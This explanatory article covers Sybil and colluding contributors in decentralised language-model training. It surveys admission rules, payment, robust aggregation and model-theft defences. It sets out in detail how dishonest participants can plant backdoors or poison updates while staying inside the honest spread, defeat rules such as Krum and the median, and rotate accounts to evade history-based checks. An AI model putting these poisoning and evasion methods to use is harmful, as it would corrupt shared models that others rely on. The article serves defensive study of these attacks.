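# Fake and colluding contributors in decentralised AI training: admission, payment and verification

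## How does an open network train a model, and where must it trust strangers?

Decentralised training means training an AI model on many computers that belong to different owners and exchange results over the ordinary internet. A large language model is normally trained in a data centre, where one company controls thousands of identical chips connected by very fast links. In a decentralised run, the chips (GPUs, which do nearly all the arithmetic) are in homes, universities and rented server rooms, and their owners can leave halfway through. Some networks pay the owners in cryptocurrency, and some let anyone join anonymously.

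These runs are still small. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* estimates that the largest models from three leading companies in the field took about 1,000 times less computation than the centralised frontier, though those models don't include Covenant-72B, the biggest of the runs below. Unlike a data centre operator, an organiser who lets strangers in receives files of numbers from people they cannot identify, and has to decide whether to mix those numbers into the model and whether to pay for them.

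### One round of training

A model is a long list of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts them to lower the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a piece of text. The gradient gives how fast the loss would rise or fall if each parameter were increased slightly. The computer moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process on fresh text, tens of thousands of times or more.

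Several machines can share this work if each holds a copy of the model, computes a gradient on different text and averages its result with the others. Machines in a data centre exchange gradients after every step. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such exchange would take tens of minutes over a home connection for a model with billions of parameters. Open networks therefore exchange less data, and do so less often.

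Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, shows how. A contributor in that run was an operator with at least eight high-end data-centre GPUs. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a round that went like this:

1. Every contributor starts with an identical copy of the model.
2. Each trains its copy for 30 steps on the text assigned to it, within a fixed window of 20 minutes. The copies now differ.
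3. Each subtracts its new parameters from the old ones. The difference is the pseudo-gradient, which does the job of a gradient but sums up 30 steps instead of one.
4. Each compresses the result. Out of every block of 4,096 numbers it keeps the 64 largest in size and rounds them to two bits. It stores what it left out and adds a slightly reduced version of that remainder to the next round's result. The file shrinks more than 146-fold.
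5. Each uploads its file to a cloud folder that the others can read. A validator, a participant that scores what contributors send in, selects at most 20 files.
6. Every contributor downloads the selected files, averages them and subtracts the average from the model it held at the start of the round. All the copies match again, and the next round begins.

Communication took about 70 seconds a round, so the machines spent some 94.5% of their time computing.

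The averaging in the last step is called aggregation. The new parameters are θ(t+1) = θ(t) − α × (average pseudo-gradient), where α is the outer learning rate, which was 1 for most of the run. Suppose one parameter starts at 0.500 and three contributors finish their local steps with 0.480, 0.470 and 0.490. Their pseudo-gradients are 0.020, 0.030 and 0.010, the average is 0.020, and the shared parameter moves to 0.480. The result would be the same whether a contributor got 0.020 from twenty minutes of honest computation, copied it from someone else's file, or made it up.

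Contributors must also trust the validator to score them honestly. Psyche, built by the company Nous Research, spreads the checking among contributors. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes a program on the Solana blockchain (a public ledger that many computers keep jointly) that holds the list of participants and supplies the random numbers used to assign training data and choose who acts as a witness to the others' work. Contributors are also supposed to recompute and compare one another's results, but Nous admitted at the launch that a practical version of this check was "still an open problem".

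### Splitting the model into stages

A contributor to Covenant-72B had to hold the whole model, which rules out a home computer. Pipeline splitting removes that requirement by giving each machine only some of the model's layers. Pluralis Research, the company behind Agora, used it for Pluralis-8B, an 8.6-billion-parameter model trained from 14 May to 23 June 2026. Its 32 layers formed seven stages, and each machine held one. A coordinating process sent a piece of text to a machine in the first stage, passed the intermediate result to a machine in the second, and so on to the last, which computed the loss. The gradients then travelled back along the same route. Machines with the same stage averaged 5% of their parameters every 20 steps to stop their copies drifting apart.

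Here a stranger's output goes straight into the next machine's computation without a validator checking it first. Pluralis limited this risk by running much of the system itself. Its own machines ran the first and last stages, took four places in each of the five middle stages, and did all of the averaging. Avraham and colleagues say Pluralis kept the averaging to itself for reliability. *Agora* calls the system permissionless in its subtitle but states in the body that "this run was not decentralized".

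### Who may join

In a whitelisted run, the organiser approves each contributor beforehand. In a permissionless run, anyone who meets the protocol's rules can join without approval. The main runs to date include both kinds, and one is a borderline case.

| Run | Parameters | Training text, in tokens (word fragments) | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Whitelisted |
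| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Whitelisted |
| Templar-1B | 1.2 billion | 100–200 billion (estimate) | Permissionless |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Permissionless |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | Open to applicants, through a gate that Pluralis ran |

The company Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-1 in December 2024 (Clark 2025, *Import AI 409*). Its training used at most 14 sites with 112 GPUs between them. The token count for Consilience is for the version that Lidin and colleagues tested; Nous had planned to train on 20 trillion tokens. Nous planned to start Psyche as a "permissioned testnet" and open it later, but in 2026 Lidin and colleagues still classed Consilience as whitelisted. According to Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3*, the company has since used Psyche for all of that model's post-training (the tuning that follows the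 main training), on machines in several data centres.

Templar-1B has the strongest claim to openness. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, report that they had no control over who registered or what hardware participants used. They believe Templar-1B was the first language model that anyone could help pre-train without approval. The training ran on Bittensor, a blockchain that pays participants in its own tokens. Covenant-72B used the same blockchain and open registration, although its entry requirement of eight B200 GPUs is hard to meet.

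Pluralis-8B is hard to classify as either permissionless or whitelisted. An automatic gatekeeper, the Authorizer, measured the memory, bandwidth and latency of each applicant's machine and checked that it ran an unmodified copy of the software. For identification, the instructions in Pluralis Research's *Running Agora* call for only an access token from Hugging Face (a website for sharing models) and an optional email address. No member of staff vetted applicants one by one, so "whitelisted" would be the wrong word. But "permissionless" also seems a stretch, because Pluralis set the limits for admission, could change them during the run, and could shut a machine out by declining to renew its credential. It also admitted no more than about 60 contributors at a time. Of the 612 internet addresses that tried to join, 208 ever got in.

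Checking that a machine has an unmodified copy of the software when it joins reveals little about what it does afterwards. Pluralis Research's *Agora*, an undated overview on the company's website, lists defence against peers who join in order to disrupt training as future work, "not yet implemented". Pluralis has since moved on to a larger model. Its *What is Agora?* lists Pluralis-13B, a systems test from September 2026 on 62.4 billion tokens in which machines passed their results directly to each other.

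The participation figures from these runs are counts of machines, addresses or accounts, not people. Pluralis reports 330 contributor machines but only 208 admitted addresses. Lidin and colleagues found that at least 70 accounts contributed updates to Covenant-72B. They call this a lower bound on the number of participants because an account can change hands. That follows only if no operator held more than one account, which open registration does not guarantee.

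### What a dishonest participant can do

Free-riding, where a contributor tries to get paid without spending electricity on the work, is the easiest way to cheat. In the simplest case, which Snewin describes in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, a machine sends random gradients because they take less computation than correct ones. Snewin was writing about Node0, an earlier Pluralis run with more than 1,700 GPUs, whose only defence was what he calls a weak check on the integrity of the code. The free-rider doesn't intend to harm the model, but does so if enough random gradients get into the average.

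Contributors can also avoid the work by copying. On Templar-1B every contributor could read every other contributor's folder, so one could download another's file and post it again before the round closed. An operator could also register several times and upload one file under each name. Lidin and colleagues list both tricks. A copied file is harder to catch than a random one because it is a good update, and a validator that checks only whether the file improves the model will pass it.

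Other attackers care about the model rather than the money. The cruder ones try to make it worse. Lidin and colleagues point out that a single update with enormous values could ruin the average, which is why Templar-1B rescaled all updates to the same magnitude before averaging them. Some bad updates are accidental. A machine may have fallen a few steps behind the others, or its owner may have tried a change in the hope of better pay and got it wrong. Contributors who send bad updates, whether malicious or faulty, are usually called Byzantine.

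A backdoor is a subtler kind of poisoning. The attacker teaches the model a behaviour that appears only on certain inputs, such as inserting a security flaw into code whenever the request contains a particular phrase. The model performs as well as before on all other inputs, so a validator that measures loss on ordinary text may not detect the backdoor.

Whoever checks the work can score it dishonestly. A validator's scores determine who gets paid and whose files enter the average, so a corrupt validator can favour its own accounts and shut out honest rivals. Having contributors do the checking spreads this power among them but doesn't remove it. On Psyche, the coordinating program removes a machine once enough others report that it has stopped responding, so a group of liars could in principle expel an honest one. Agora has a related weakness because any admitted machine can write to its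 shared records. Avraham and colleagues address this by accepting reports of training progress only if they are signed by a machine entitled to make them.

### Fair payment and the integrity of the run

A network needs to protect both fair payment and the integrity of the training run, and securing one does not necessarily secure the other. Payment is fair when contributors are paid in proportion to the useful work they did. The run has integrity when the trained model is what the agreed data and procedure would have produced, within stated tolerances.

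If ten contributors each earn $10 a round for training on their own portion of text, and in one round the tenth just copies the ninth's file, then payment has failed, because a tenth of the money bought no work. The model hardly suffers, though. The ninth portion of text counts twice and the tenth not at all, which makes the averaged update about as noisy as one from 8.3 independent contributors instead of ten. Runs of this kind routinely have shortfalls of that size. Covenant-72B, for example, had room for 20 contributors a round and averaged 16.9.

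Suppose the tenth contributor trains on all of its assigned text, then adds a few hundred documents of its own that teach the model a backdoor. Its update lowers the loss as much as the other contributors' updates do, and its computation was worth $10. But the model now has a behaviour that it would never have learned from the agreed data. Even if saboteurs forfeit the fee, the network would have to find the backdoor before it could withhold payment, and measuring a contributor's work would not reveal it.

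Templar-1B paid contributors according to their scores, but averaged only the contributions of the 15 highest scorers, giving each equal weight. The run also shows that a sensible payment policy can leave integrity undefined, since without a fixed procedure there is nothing to check the finished model against. Contributors could use more text than the standard script called for, or different settings, and the scoring rewarded them if the model improved. Lidin and colleagues think this worked, because for the first half of the run the loss fell faster than in a conventionally trained comparison model. They cannot say how much text each contributor used, so the total in the table is an estimate.

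For integrity in the strict sense, a network must specify the data and the computation closely enough for someone to compare the returned result with the expected one. The comparison has to allow for small differences because, as Nous Research explains, two identical chips may give slightly different results on the same data as rounding errors build up over billions of operations. If the tolerance is too tight, the network rejects honest contributors, but if it is too loose, an attacker can push the model a little in every round without leaving the permitted range.

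## What does one operator gain from many accounts, and why are fakes hard to rule out?

On many open networks, an account is just a cryptographic key, and a laptop can generate thousands of keys in minutes, though some networks charge to register one. An operator's gain from extra accounts depends on what the rules give each account. At the very least, a new account has no record of past misconduct.

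The clearest gain is extra votes. Classical voting protocols for computers are designed for a fixed list of members and stay safe while fewer than a third of them are faulty. If anyone can join the list, one operator facing 25 honest members needs 13 accounts to break that guarantee. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026), which tests ways of approving new versions of a jointly trained model, reports that one vote per account fails once the fakes outnumber the honest voters.

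Extra accounts can also bring in extra pay. Suppose a network splits $100 a round equally among all accounts that send an acceptable update, and ten honest operators with one account each get $10. If one of them registers nine more accounts and sends a lightly altered copy of its own update from each, it holds 10 of the 19 accounts and collects about $53 without using more electricity.

More accounts can also give an operator more chances of being selected, because Covenant-72B averaged together at most 20 files a round and Psyche draws its witnesses at random. If a network picks three checkers at random from 200 accounts and one operator holds 100 of them, all three will belong to that operator about one time in eight. Networks usually protect against a bad machine by giving the same job to several machines, but this fails if they all have the same owner.

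### Stealing a model piece by piece

A network that splits its model into stages could in principle charge for use of the finished model and share the income among those who trained it, since no contributor holds all the stages. That plan fails if someone collects them all. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Pluralis Research, describes a "piecewise Sybil attack", in which an attacker joins, copies the stage they receive, leaves, and returns under a new name until they have the full set. Limiting each participant to one stage doesn't stop this, because a returning attacker looks like a new participant.

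Suppose a model is split into S stages with R machines working on each, and an attacker owns a fraction p of the machines in the pool. If the network assigns places at random at every time step, the chance that the attacker has held a place in every stage at least once after T steps is [1 − (1 − p)^(RT)]^S. With 10 stages, 10 machines on each, and an attacker who owns one machine in a pool of 1,000, the chance is above 99.9% after 1,000 reshuffles. A real network would not reshuffle so freely, which would slow the attacker, but a long training run has a great many steps.

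Under Long and colleagues' defence, model stages from different times don't work together. At intervals, the machine running one stage generates a random invertible matrix (one that another matrix can undo exactly) and multiplies the stage's outgoing weights by it. The machine running the next stage multiplies that stage's incoming weights by the inverse. The two changes cancel, so the whole model computes what it did before. Both machines then delete the matrix.

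In a simplified example with single numbers, one stage multiplies its input by 6 and the next by 5, so together they multiply it by 30. A transform of 2 multiplies the first number by 2 and divides the second by 2, giving 12 and 2.5. A later transform of 4 does the same with 4, giving 48 and 0.625. The product is still 30 after each transform. A thief who copied the 12 before the second transform and the 0.625 after it gets 7.5, and would need to know the 4 to repair it. In a real model the missing factor is a matrix, with 2,048 rows and columns for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model that Long and colleagues used.

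Participants learn the transforms that their own stage applies, so they can convert weights between neighbouring time steps. The protocol therefore makes newcomers wait two steps before they get a stage. In a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, a thief then has to get every stage within three consecutive steps, and the chance of success falls to roughly (T − 2)(3pR)^S. For the attacker with one machine in 1,000, the chance is less than one in a trillion.

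The result depends heavily on the attacker being small. Long and colleagues assume that most participants are honest, but their formula requires much more than an honest majority. They suggest keeping 3pR below about 0.2, where p is the attacker's share of the pool and R is the number of machines per stage. With ten machines per stage, the attacker must hold less than 0.7% of the pool. An attacker with 5% would have about a 9% chance of succeeding in any given window of three steps, and would be nearly certain to succeed over a thousand steps. (This uses the exact formula, since the approximation is inaccurate for an attacker this large.) The paper adds measures that would make the attack harder, such as keeping a machine in the stage it first received. Extra accounts alone don't raise p, because each participant must prove that it has at least one machine able to run a stage.

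The experiments used small models. Ten thousand transforms left the predictions of two language models, with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, practically unchanged at standard precision. In training runs on GPT-2, an older language model, transforms that only rotate or reflect made no visible difference to the loss and increased training time by 1.6%. These runs used the Muon optimiser because the method does not carry over directly to Adam, which is more common.

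Long and colleagues then simulated a theft by stitching together Llama layers with mismatched transforms. Perplexity, another way of expressing the loss, rose above 60,000, about as high as an untrained model's. Bringing it down to 20 took at least 60% of the computation needed to train a model from scratch.

The experiments all ran on a single machine, with no real network, and included no attempt to extract secrets from timing or memory use. The stitching experiment also treated every layer as a separate stage. A real network would probably split the model in fewer places, so a thief would have fewer mismatches to repair and might need less retraining. An attacker who sees the same input cross a boundary at both times can solve for the missing matrix, although Long and colleagues consider this impractical to arrange and easy to prevent.

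The defence also has a drawback for the integrity of the run, because nobody can inspect the complete weights if nobody ever holds them. According to the paper, this prevents some safety evaluations.

### Why strangers cannot prove that they are different people

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002), which gave the attack its name, argues that in a large system without a central authority, it is practically impossible to stop the same operator from coming back under another name, although that would be a simpler solution.

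Douceur distinguishes entities, the actual participants, from identities, the names they use. Participants know a stranger only through messages, so they see the identity but not the entity behind it. His model favours the defenders by assuming that every message arrives within a bounded time, nobody can block anyone else's messages, and cryptography works. If fakes get through even under these conditions, a real network is unlikely to keep them out.

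Without an authority, a participant can test a stranger directly or accept the word of others. A direct test has to demand something that one entity could not do alone. Douceur gives three examples:

- The challenger asks for replies within a short interval, which tests communication capacity.
- It sends each identity a large amount of unique data to store, then asks for random excerpts.
- It sets each identity a different puzzle. The solver must find numbers that, combined with a random value from the challenger and run through a hash function (which scrambles its input unpredictably), give a result ending in a chosen number of zero bits. Each extra zero doubles the work, while checking the answer takes a single calculation.

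None of these tests limits an operator to one account. If the weakest machine the network wants to admit can pass one test, an operator with ρ times that machine's resources can pass ρ tests. The network must also test everyone at the same time, or a single machine can pass under one name, free its resources and pass again under another, any number of times. Storage tests are a partial exception because the challenger can keep asking for excerpts of the data for months, but the test data then fills most of the disk throughout.

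Letting accepted identities vouch for newcomers makes faking easier. If a newcomer needs five of them to vouch for it, five cheats can get any number of invented accounts accepted. Two cheats can do the same if they have the combined resources of seven minimal machines, because they can first pass enough tests to create the five identities they need. Even a cheat with one weak machine can gain if the honest members run their tests at different times. With 100 honest members and five needed to vouch for each newcomer, the cheat can take the tests of 20 separate groups of five, using a new name each time, and end up with 20 identities that everyone accepts.

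If a system can tolerate a fraction φ of its accounts being bad, it can tolerate only a fraction φ/g of its operators being bad when each bad operator can run g accounts. For example, a network that is safe with up to a third of its accounts bad is safe with only one bad operator in 30 if each can run ten accounts.

Douceur says a system could avoid all this only if participants had nearly identical resources, everyone tested every identity at once, and each newcomer had more participants vouching for it than there are faulty participants in the whole system. He thought no large system could meet these conditions.

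Participants in an open training network can differ widely in resources. One person with a single graphics card and a company with thousands may both join a run that splits the model. The entry requirement for Covenant-72B sets only a minimum. An operator with 80 B200 GPUs could still have appeared as ten contributors with eight each and done all of the work honestly.

Testing everyone at once looks more feasible, since training rounds already run on a common clock. An operator who really trains for ten accounts in the same 20 minutes needs ten sets of hardware. But unlike the answers to Douceur's puzzles, which are quick to check and can't be reused for another identity, a training update takes a lot of computation to check and is easy to copy. Unless a validator can tell fresh work from a disguised copy, an operator can submit one machine's work for several accounts.

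The condition on vouchers fails because nobody knows how many participants are dishonest, so nobody can set the number of vouchers safely above it.

Well-designed resource tests still tie the number of accounts an operator can run to the amount of hardware it has, which is much better than no limit. *Improving resistance to Sybil attacks in decentralized networks using the RTCT protocol* (Parkhomenko, Myrutenko and colleagues, 2026) proposes repeating the tests at random times, so that every account has a running cost. A rich operator can still run many accounts.

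### Letting an authority decide

The argument changes if the network can rely on somebody to tie each identity to one entity. Many systems do this implicitly. Douceur mentions a storage system that names machines partly by their internet addresses, and so depends on the body that allocates those addresses. He warned that an unrelated change can break such an arrangement. His example was a proposed privacy extension to internet addressing that would have undone much of this central allocation. Pluralis relied on Hugging Face in a similar way when it asked for a Hugging Face token, but the token offers little protection if one person can open several accounts there.

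An explicit authority can do better, but someone must check that each entity gets only one certificate. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offers no method for ensuring this. In practice it takes manual or face-to-face checks, which may be slow and expensive in a large system. The authority must also find and cancel lost or stolen certificates.

Hospitals are easy to verify because public authorities already license them. In *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026) built a system in which hospitals train a shared model without exchanging patient records. A trusted issuer, such as a licensing board, checks each hospital and signs a digital credential for it. Before sending an update, the hospital submits a fingerprint of the file to a program on a blockchain, which accepts fingerprints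 only from senders with a credential. The machine that averages the updates ignores any file without an accepted fingerprint.

The test used 546,028 hospital admissions, split among ten simulated hospitals. The model predicted which patients would die in hospital. Its score was the chance that it would rate a random patient who died as higher risk than a random survivor, so random guessing would score 0.5. Without an attack, the model scored about 0.87.

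The most realistic fakes trained on real records with the outcomes reversed. Plain averaging scored 0.250 when ten of them joined the ten hospitals. Taking the median of each parameter scored 0.883 against five fakes but only 0.186 against ten. With the credential check, the score stayed at about 0.87, even with 15 fakes.

The system rejected all 15,785 updates that fakes tried to register during training. This mainly confirms that the software works as designed, because a check for a valid credential will turn away anyone without one, as Tertulino and colleagues acknowledge. The ten hospitals were also subsets of a single hospital system's records, and the model had only 4,225 parameters.

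Fakes can be hard to recognise by what they send. FoolsGold, another defence in the comparison, gives less weight to participants whose updates resemble one another too closely. It caught fakes that sent identical random files even when they made up 60% of the participants. But when each of five fakes added its own noise, the honest hospitals' updates resembled one another more than the fakes' did, because the hospitals were all learning the same task. By round 26 FoolsGold had given the fakes all of the weight, and the final score was 0.464.

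Credentials did not protect against dishonest hospitals. In a test with no fakes, the largest hospital reversed the outcomes in its records, and the mean score over three runs fell to 0.746. It fell to 0.411 when the two largest did this. Taking the median of the admitted updates restored it to 0.89, because two hospitals out of ten are a small minority. Tertulino and colleagues did not test hospitals that plan an attack together.

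Requiring credentials would make AI training in general much less open. A network that admits only known institutions is using a whitelist, which excludes a student who has a good graphics card but no licence. Everyone also has to trust the issuer, since a careless or corrupt one can certify hospitals that don't exist. Members also lose some privacy, because the blockchain records who received authorisation and which update each member sent. Tertulino and colleagues released code that should let a member prove membership without revealing which member it is, but they have not evaluated it.

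### One person, one account

Proof of personhood tries to give each person exactly one account without requiring a licence or institution. Parkhomenko and colleagues describe several methods. People can meet in person at set times and certify each other's attendance. A device can scan their irises, or acquaintances can vouch for them. In the Idena project, all users solve puzzles meant for humans in the same scheduled session, so that one person can't keep up with several accounts.

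The meetings and timed sessions are resource tests in Douceur's sense, and they come closer to his conditions than hardware tests do. One company may have a thousand times as many GPUs as another participant, but nobody can be in two places at once. The puzzles are weaker because they work only as long as software can't solve them.

Such schemes are more open than a list of institutions, but they exclude people who can't attend, have no scanner nearby or don't want to take part. They also require sensitive information, such as a biometric scan or a list of acquaintances. A network can hide from other participants which account belongs to which person, but each person still has to trust whoever checked them.

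In AI training, counting people also reveals little about how many machines are taking part. Long and colleagues' own design allows one participant to run several. A cloud company can legitimately offer 50 machines to a training run, and a limit of one machine per person would exclude most of them. If the company registers all 50 under its own name, the network can pay for the work of 50 machines and still count the company once when it votes or checks results. The company would be carrying out a Sybil attack if it instead registered them through 50 accounts that appeared to belong to different operators.

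### Real participants can still work together

Even if every account belongs to a different person or firm, ten operators can still agree privately to approve one another's work or push the model in the same direction. This coordination between separate operators is called collusion. An identity check can expose duplicate accounts but not such an agreement, because every credential is genuine. In Douceur's formula, perfect identification reduces g to 1 but doesn't change the number of real participants who are dishonest, and in a network of 30, ten dishonest participants are already a third.

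An identity check also doesn't stop people from selling access to their accounts. Parkhomenko and colleagues observe that proof of personhood limits an attacker to the number of real people they can recruit or fake. Recruiting may be simple. Someone with no interest in AI could pass the check and sell the key. They could also keep the key and upload whatever files the buyer supplies, which would leave no account transfer to detect.

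An authority that learns of such a deal can cancel the credential. In the hospital system, the cancellation applies to every later update, but any update the program has already accepted stays in that round's average.

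## How much damage can a coalition do when updates are averaged?

Suppose four honest contributors send the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 for one parameter, so the average is 2.5. If a fifth account sends 1,000, the average jumps to 202. The attacker can move the average to any value. Sending −60, for example, would bring it to −10.

The median, the middle value once the updates are in order, is much harder to distort. With the fifth account at 1,000 the median is 3, and it would still be 3 if that account sent a million. Three fakes at 1,000 raise it only to 4, a value that an honest contributor sent. With five fakes, though, the middle value is a fake one, so the median is 1,000. The result is the same whether the five accounts belong to one operator or to five colluding operators.

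A network can also keep the average and rescale every update to the same magnitude, as Templar-1B did. That deals with the lone account at 1,000, but a coalition can still have disproportionate influence. Honest updates are noisy, so only part of each one points in the useful direction, while a coalition can point its updates entirely in the opposite direction. If honest updates have a quarter of their length in the useful direction, a coalition with 20% of the places stops progress, because 0.8 × 0.25 − 0.2 = 0. In a full Covenant-72B round, 20% would be four places.

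### Rules that resist extreme values

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits how far a few bad updates can move the result. Most of the research dates from 2017 to 2023 and concerns federated learning, in which phones or institutions such as hospitals train a shared model without handing over their data. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) compares the main rules and adds a new one, CenteredClip. In the definitions below, there are n updates, x₁ to xₙ, and the network is designed to handle up to q bad ones. The straight-line distance between two updates a and b is written ‖a − b‖.

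- **Coordinate-wise median.** For each parameter j, the result is median(x₁ⱼ, …, xₙⱼ).
- **Trimmed mean.** For each parameter, sort the n values, drop the q largest and the q smallest, and average the other n − 2q.
- **Krum.** Give each update a score, the sum of ‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² over its n − q − 2 nearest neighbours. The update with the lowest score becomes the result, and the rest count for nothing.
- **CenteredClip.** Start from a guess v, normally the previous round's result, and compute v + (1/n) × Σ (xᵢ − v) × min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖). An update within a distance τ of v counts in full. The formula shortens the pull of any other update to τ.

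Applied to the four honest values above, the rules give these results:

| Rule | One fake at 1,000 | Five fakes at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 202 | 557 |
| Median | 3 | 1,000 |
| Trimmed mean | 3 (dropping one value at each end) | 1,000 (dropping four at each end) |
| Krum | 2 or 3 | 1,000 |
| CenteredClip, with v = 2 and τ = 2 | 2.8 | 3.3 after one pass, drifting towards 1,000 with more |

A rule's breakdown point is the share of bad updates beyond which an attacker can push the result as far as they like. It is zero for the mean and just under half for the median and the trimmed mean. Krum requires n > 2q + 2, where n is the number of updates and q is the number of bad ones, so in a large network its limit is also close to half. For CenteredClip, Karimireddy and colleagues proved a guarantee only up to 10% bad updates, though they expect a more careful analysis could raise the figure.

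No rule for combining updates can withstand fake contributors once they make up more than half of the total. If five of nine contributors submit 1,000 and the other four submit values around 2.5, the values look the same whether the five or the four are fake, so they can't be used to tell which group to believe.

Some error remains even when the bad accounts are a small minority. Karimireddy and colleagues show that in the worst case the expected squared error is at least δρ², where δ is the share of bad accounts and ρ² bounds the average squared distance between two honest updates. Adding contributors doesn't lower this minimum if the share of bad accounts stays the same, so a network with 10% bad accounts has the same minimum error with 1,000 contributors as with 100.

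### The honest majority is a majority of accounts

All these guarantees depend on the number of accounts, which a Sybil attacker can increase. An operator facing 25 honest accounts needs 26 of its own to control the median. In the hospital experiment described earlier, with ten hospitals, the median withstood five fakes but failed against ten. The trimmed mean and Krum also require the network to choose q in advance, so a network that prepares for three fakes has no guarantee against eight.

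Karimireddy and colleagues suggest stopping Sybil attacks by registering all participants beforehand, perhaps with identification, which would end permissionless entry. Without registration, robust aggregation can limit the damage only if something else limits the number of accounts. A full Covenant-72B round had 20 places, so an attacker would have needed 11 for a majority. That would have taken 11 sets of the required hardware, or fewer if the validator failed to catch copied work.

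### Staying inside the normal spread

Under a robust rule, a coalition without a majority gains little by sending an extreme value such as 1,000. It can do more harm with values that an honest contributor might have sent. Honest updates differ because each contributor trains on different text, and the rule has to tolerate those differences.

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) calculates how far an attacker can shift the median. Suppose 24 of 50 accounts are fake. The attacker computes some honest updates on their own machines, uses them to estimate the mean and standard deviation of each parameter, and has every fake send the mean plus z standard deviations. If two honest values lie beyond that point, they and the fakes form a majority of 26, and the median is a fake value. The paper sets z at 1.75, which about 4% of a normal distribution exceeds. That seems slightly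 too high, because only 26 accounts are honest and two out of 26 is nearly 8%, which gives a z of about 1.4. The paper's experiments used 1.5 or less, so their results don't depend on this.

The attack was tested on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Without an attack, the model classified 59.6% of the test images correctly. In the main test, about 20% of the 51 accounts were fake and shifted every parameter by one standard deviation. Accuracy fell by 66% under Krum, by 52% under Bulyan (a rule that combines Krum with a trimmed mean) and by 45% under the trimmed mean. Under Krum, accuracy fell by a third when only 5% of the accounts were fake.

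Plain averaging did best, with a fall of 28%. Averaging dilutes moderate false updates. If 24% of accounts are off by 1.5 standard deviations, the result is off by only 0.36 standard deviations, whereas Krum may adopt a fake update in full. Returning to plain averaging would not solve the problem, because an attacker can send an enormous value from one account and moderate ones from the others. Baruch and colleagues also planted backdoors using updates that stayed within the normal spread.

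*Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) attacks the direction of the update. Earlier guarantees limited how far the combined update could be from the true gradient. But for the loss to fall, the combined update must also point roughly the same way as the true gradient, so their inner product (multiply them parameter by parameter and add up) must be positive. Near the end of training, the true gradient becomes small while the noise remains, so the combined update can be close to the true gradient and still point the wrong way.

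Two of their examples need only one parameter:

- Three honest contributors send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1. Two fakes send −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, so the model moves in the wrong direction despite an honest majority.
- Six honest contributors send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, with a mean of about 0.22. Three fakes all send −0.1. Because they sit on top of one another and close to the lowest honest values, their Krum score is 0.0244, against 0.0304 for the best honest update. Krum selects −0.1.

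Xie and colleagues derive a condition under which an attack on the median succeeds when honest accounts outnumber fakes by one. With 13 honest accounts and 12 fakes, the attack reverses the expected result once the true gradient is smaller than 1/√12 (about 0.29) times the standard deviation of the honest gradients, which eventually happens in every successful training run.

They also ran the attack on CIFAR-10 with 25 machines. The fakes computed the average honest gradient, reversed its sign, multiplied it by ε and sent it back. With 12 fakes, the median failed at large values of ε. With 11 fakes, Krum failed at small values but withstood the attack when ε was 10, because the fakes then stood out. This explains why Krum had passed an earlier test in which the attacker reversed the gradient and made it very large.

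These attackers made up nearly half of the network and knew the honest gradients. In some open networks, attackers can easily get this knowledge. Contributors to Templar-1B, for example, could read one another's files before the round closed. The rule for combining updates is also hard to keep secret if contributors apply it themselves, as they did in Covenant-72B. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks that exploit such knowledge. The attackers estimate the update the network would have made, then search for values that reverse it as far as the rule allows. Researchers have built versions of these attacks for Krum and the trimmed mean.

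The size of the damage in these experiments probably doesn't carry over to large language models. The CIFAR-10 model that Baruch and colleagues attacked had about a million parameters, some 72,000 times fewer than Covenant-72B. But the attacks exploit differences between honest contributors' updates, which also occur when training a language model.

### Why the rule must keep track of accounts

Small false updates do most of their damage by adding up over many rounds. Suppose that honest updates for a parameter average 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and one fake account sends −0.08 every round. In a single round, the fake update is one standard deviation from the mean, which is unremarkable. After 100 rounds, the average of an honest account's updates will usually be within about 0.01 of 0.02, because its errors cancel out. The fake account's average is still −0.08, ten times that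 distance away. Keeping a record of each account's updates therefore makes the fraud obvious, while checking each round separately would miss it.

Karimireddy and colleagues proved this for every method whose result would stay the same if accounts swapped names between rounds, including the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan. For any such method, there is a training problem on which the error never falls below an amount proportional to δσ²/μ, however long training lasts. σ² is the variance of an honest gradient, and μ describes how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, so the error can be larger when the minimum is flatter. CenteredClip alone doesn't avoid the problem, because it carries over the previous result but no record of who sent what.

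Their remedy is for each contributor to send a running average of its gradients, known as momentum, in place of the latest gradient:

m_new = (1 − β) × gradient + β × m_old

With β = 0.9, momentum averages each contributor's updates over roughly the last ten rounds. This reduces honest noise and narrows the normal spread, so fakes have a smaller range in which they can pass as honest. A fake can still send any numbers, but a steady push in one direction now stands out. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that, with a suitable robust rule, a measure of the remaining error falls towards zero in proportion to √(σ²/T × (1/n + δ)), where T is the number of rounds. Adding contributors shrinks 1/n, but a coalition that keeps its share δ still slows training.

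The tests used CIFAR-10 and 25 machines, of which five were malicious in most tests and 11 in the test of the reversed gradient. Momentum improved nearly all the rules. When it was combined with CenteredClip, training under both kinds of hidden attack went almost as well as training without an attacker.

The proof assumes that the same accounts are bad throughout. If the attacker can use different accounts each round, methods that keep a history face the same limit as those that don't, and no method can guarantee that training reaches the optimum. An attacker who can easily create new accounts can therefore undermine this defence, even when the fakes are a minority in every round, by discarding each account before its record becomes suspicious.

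### When honest contributors have different data

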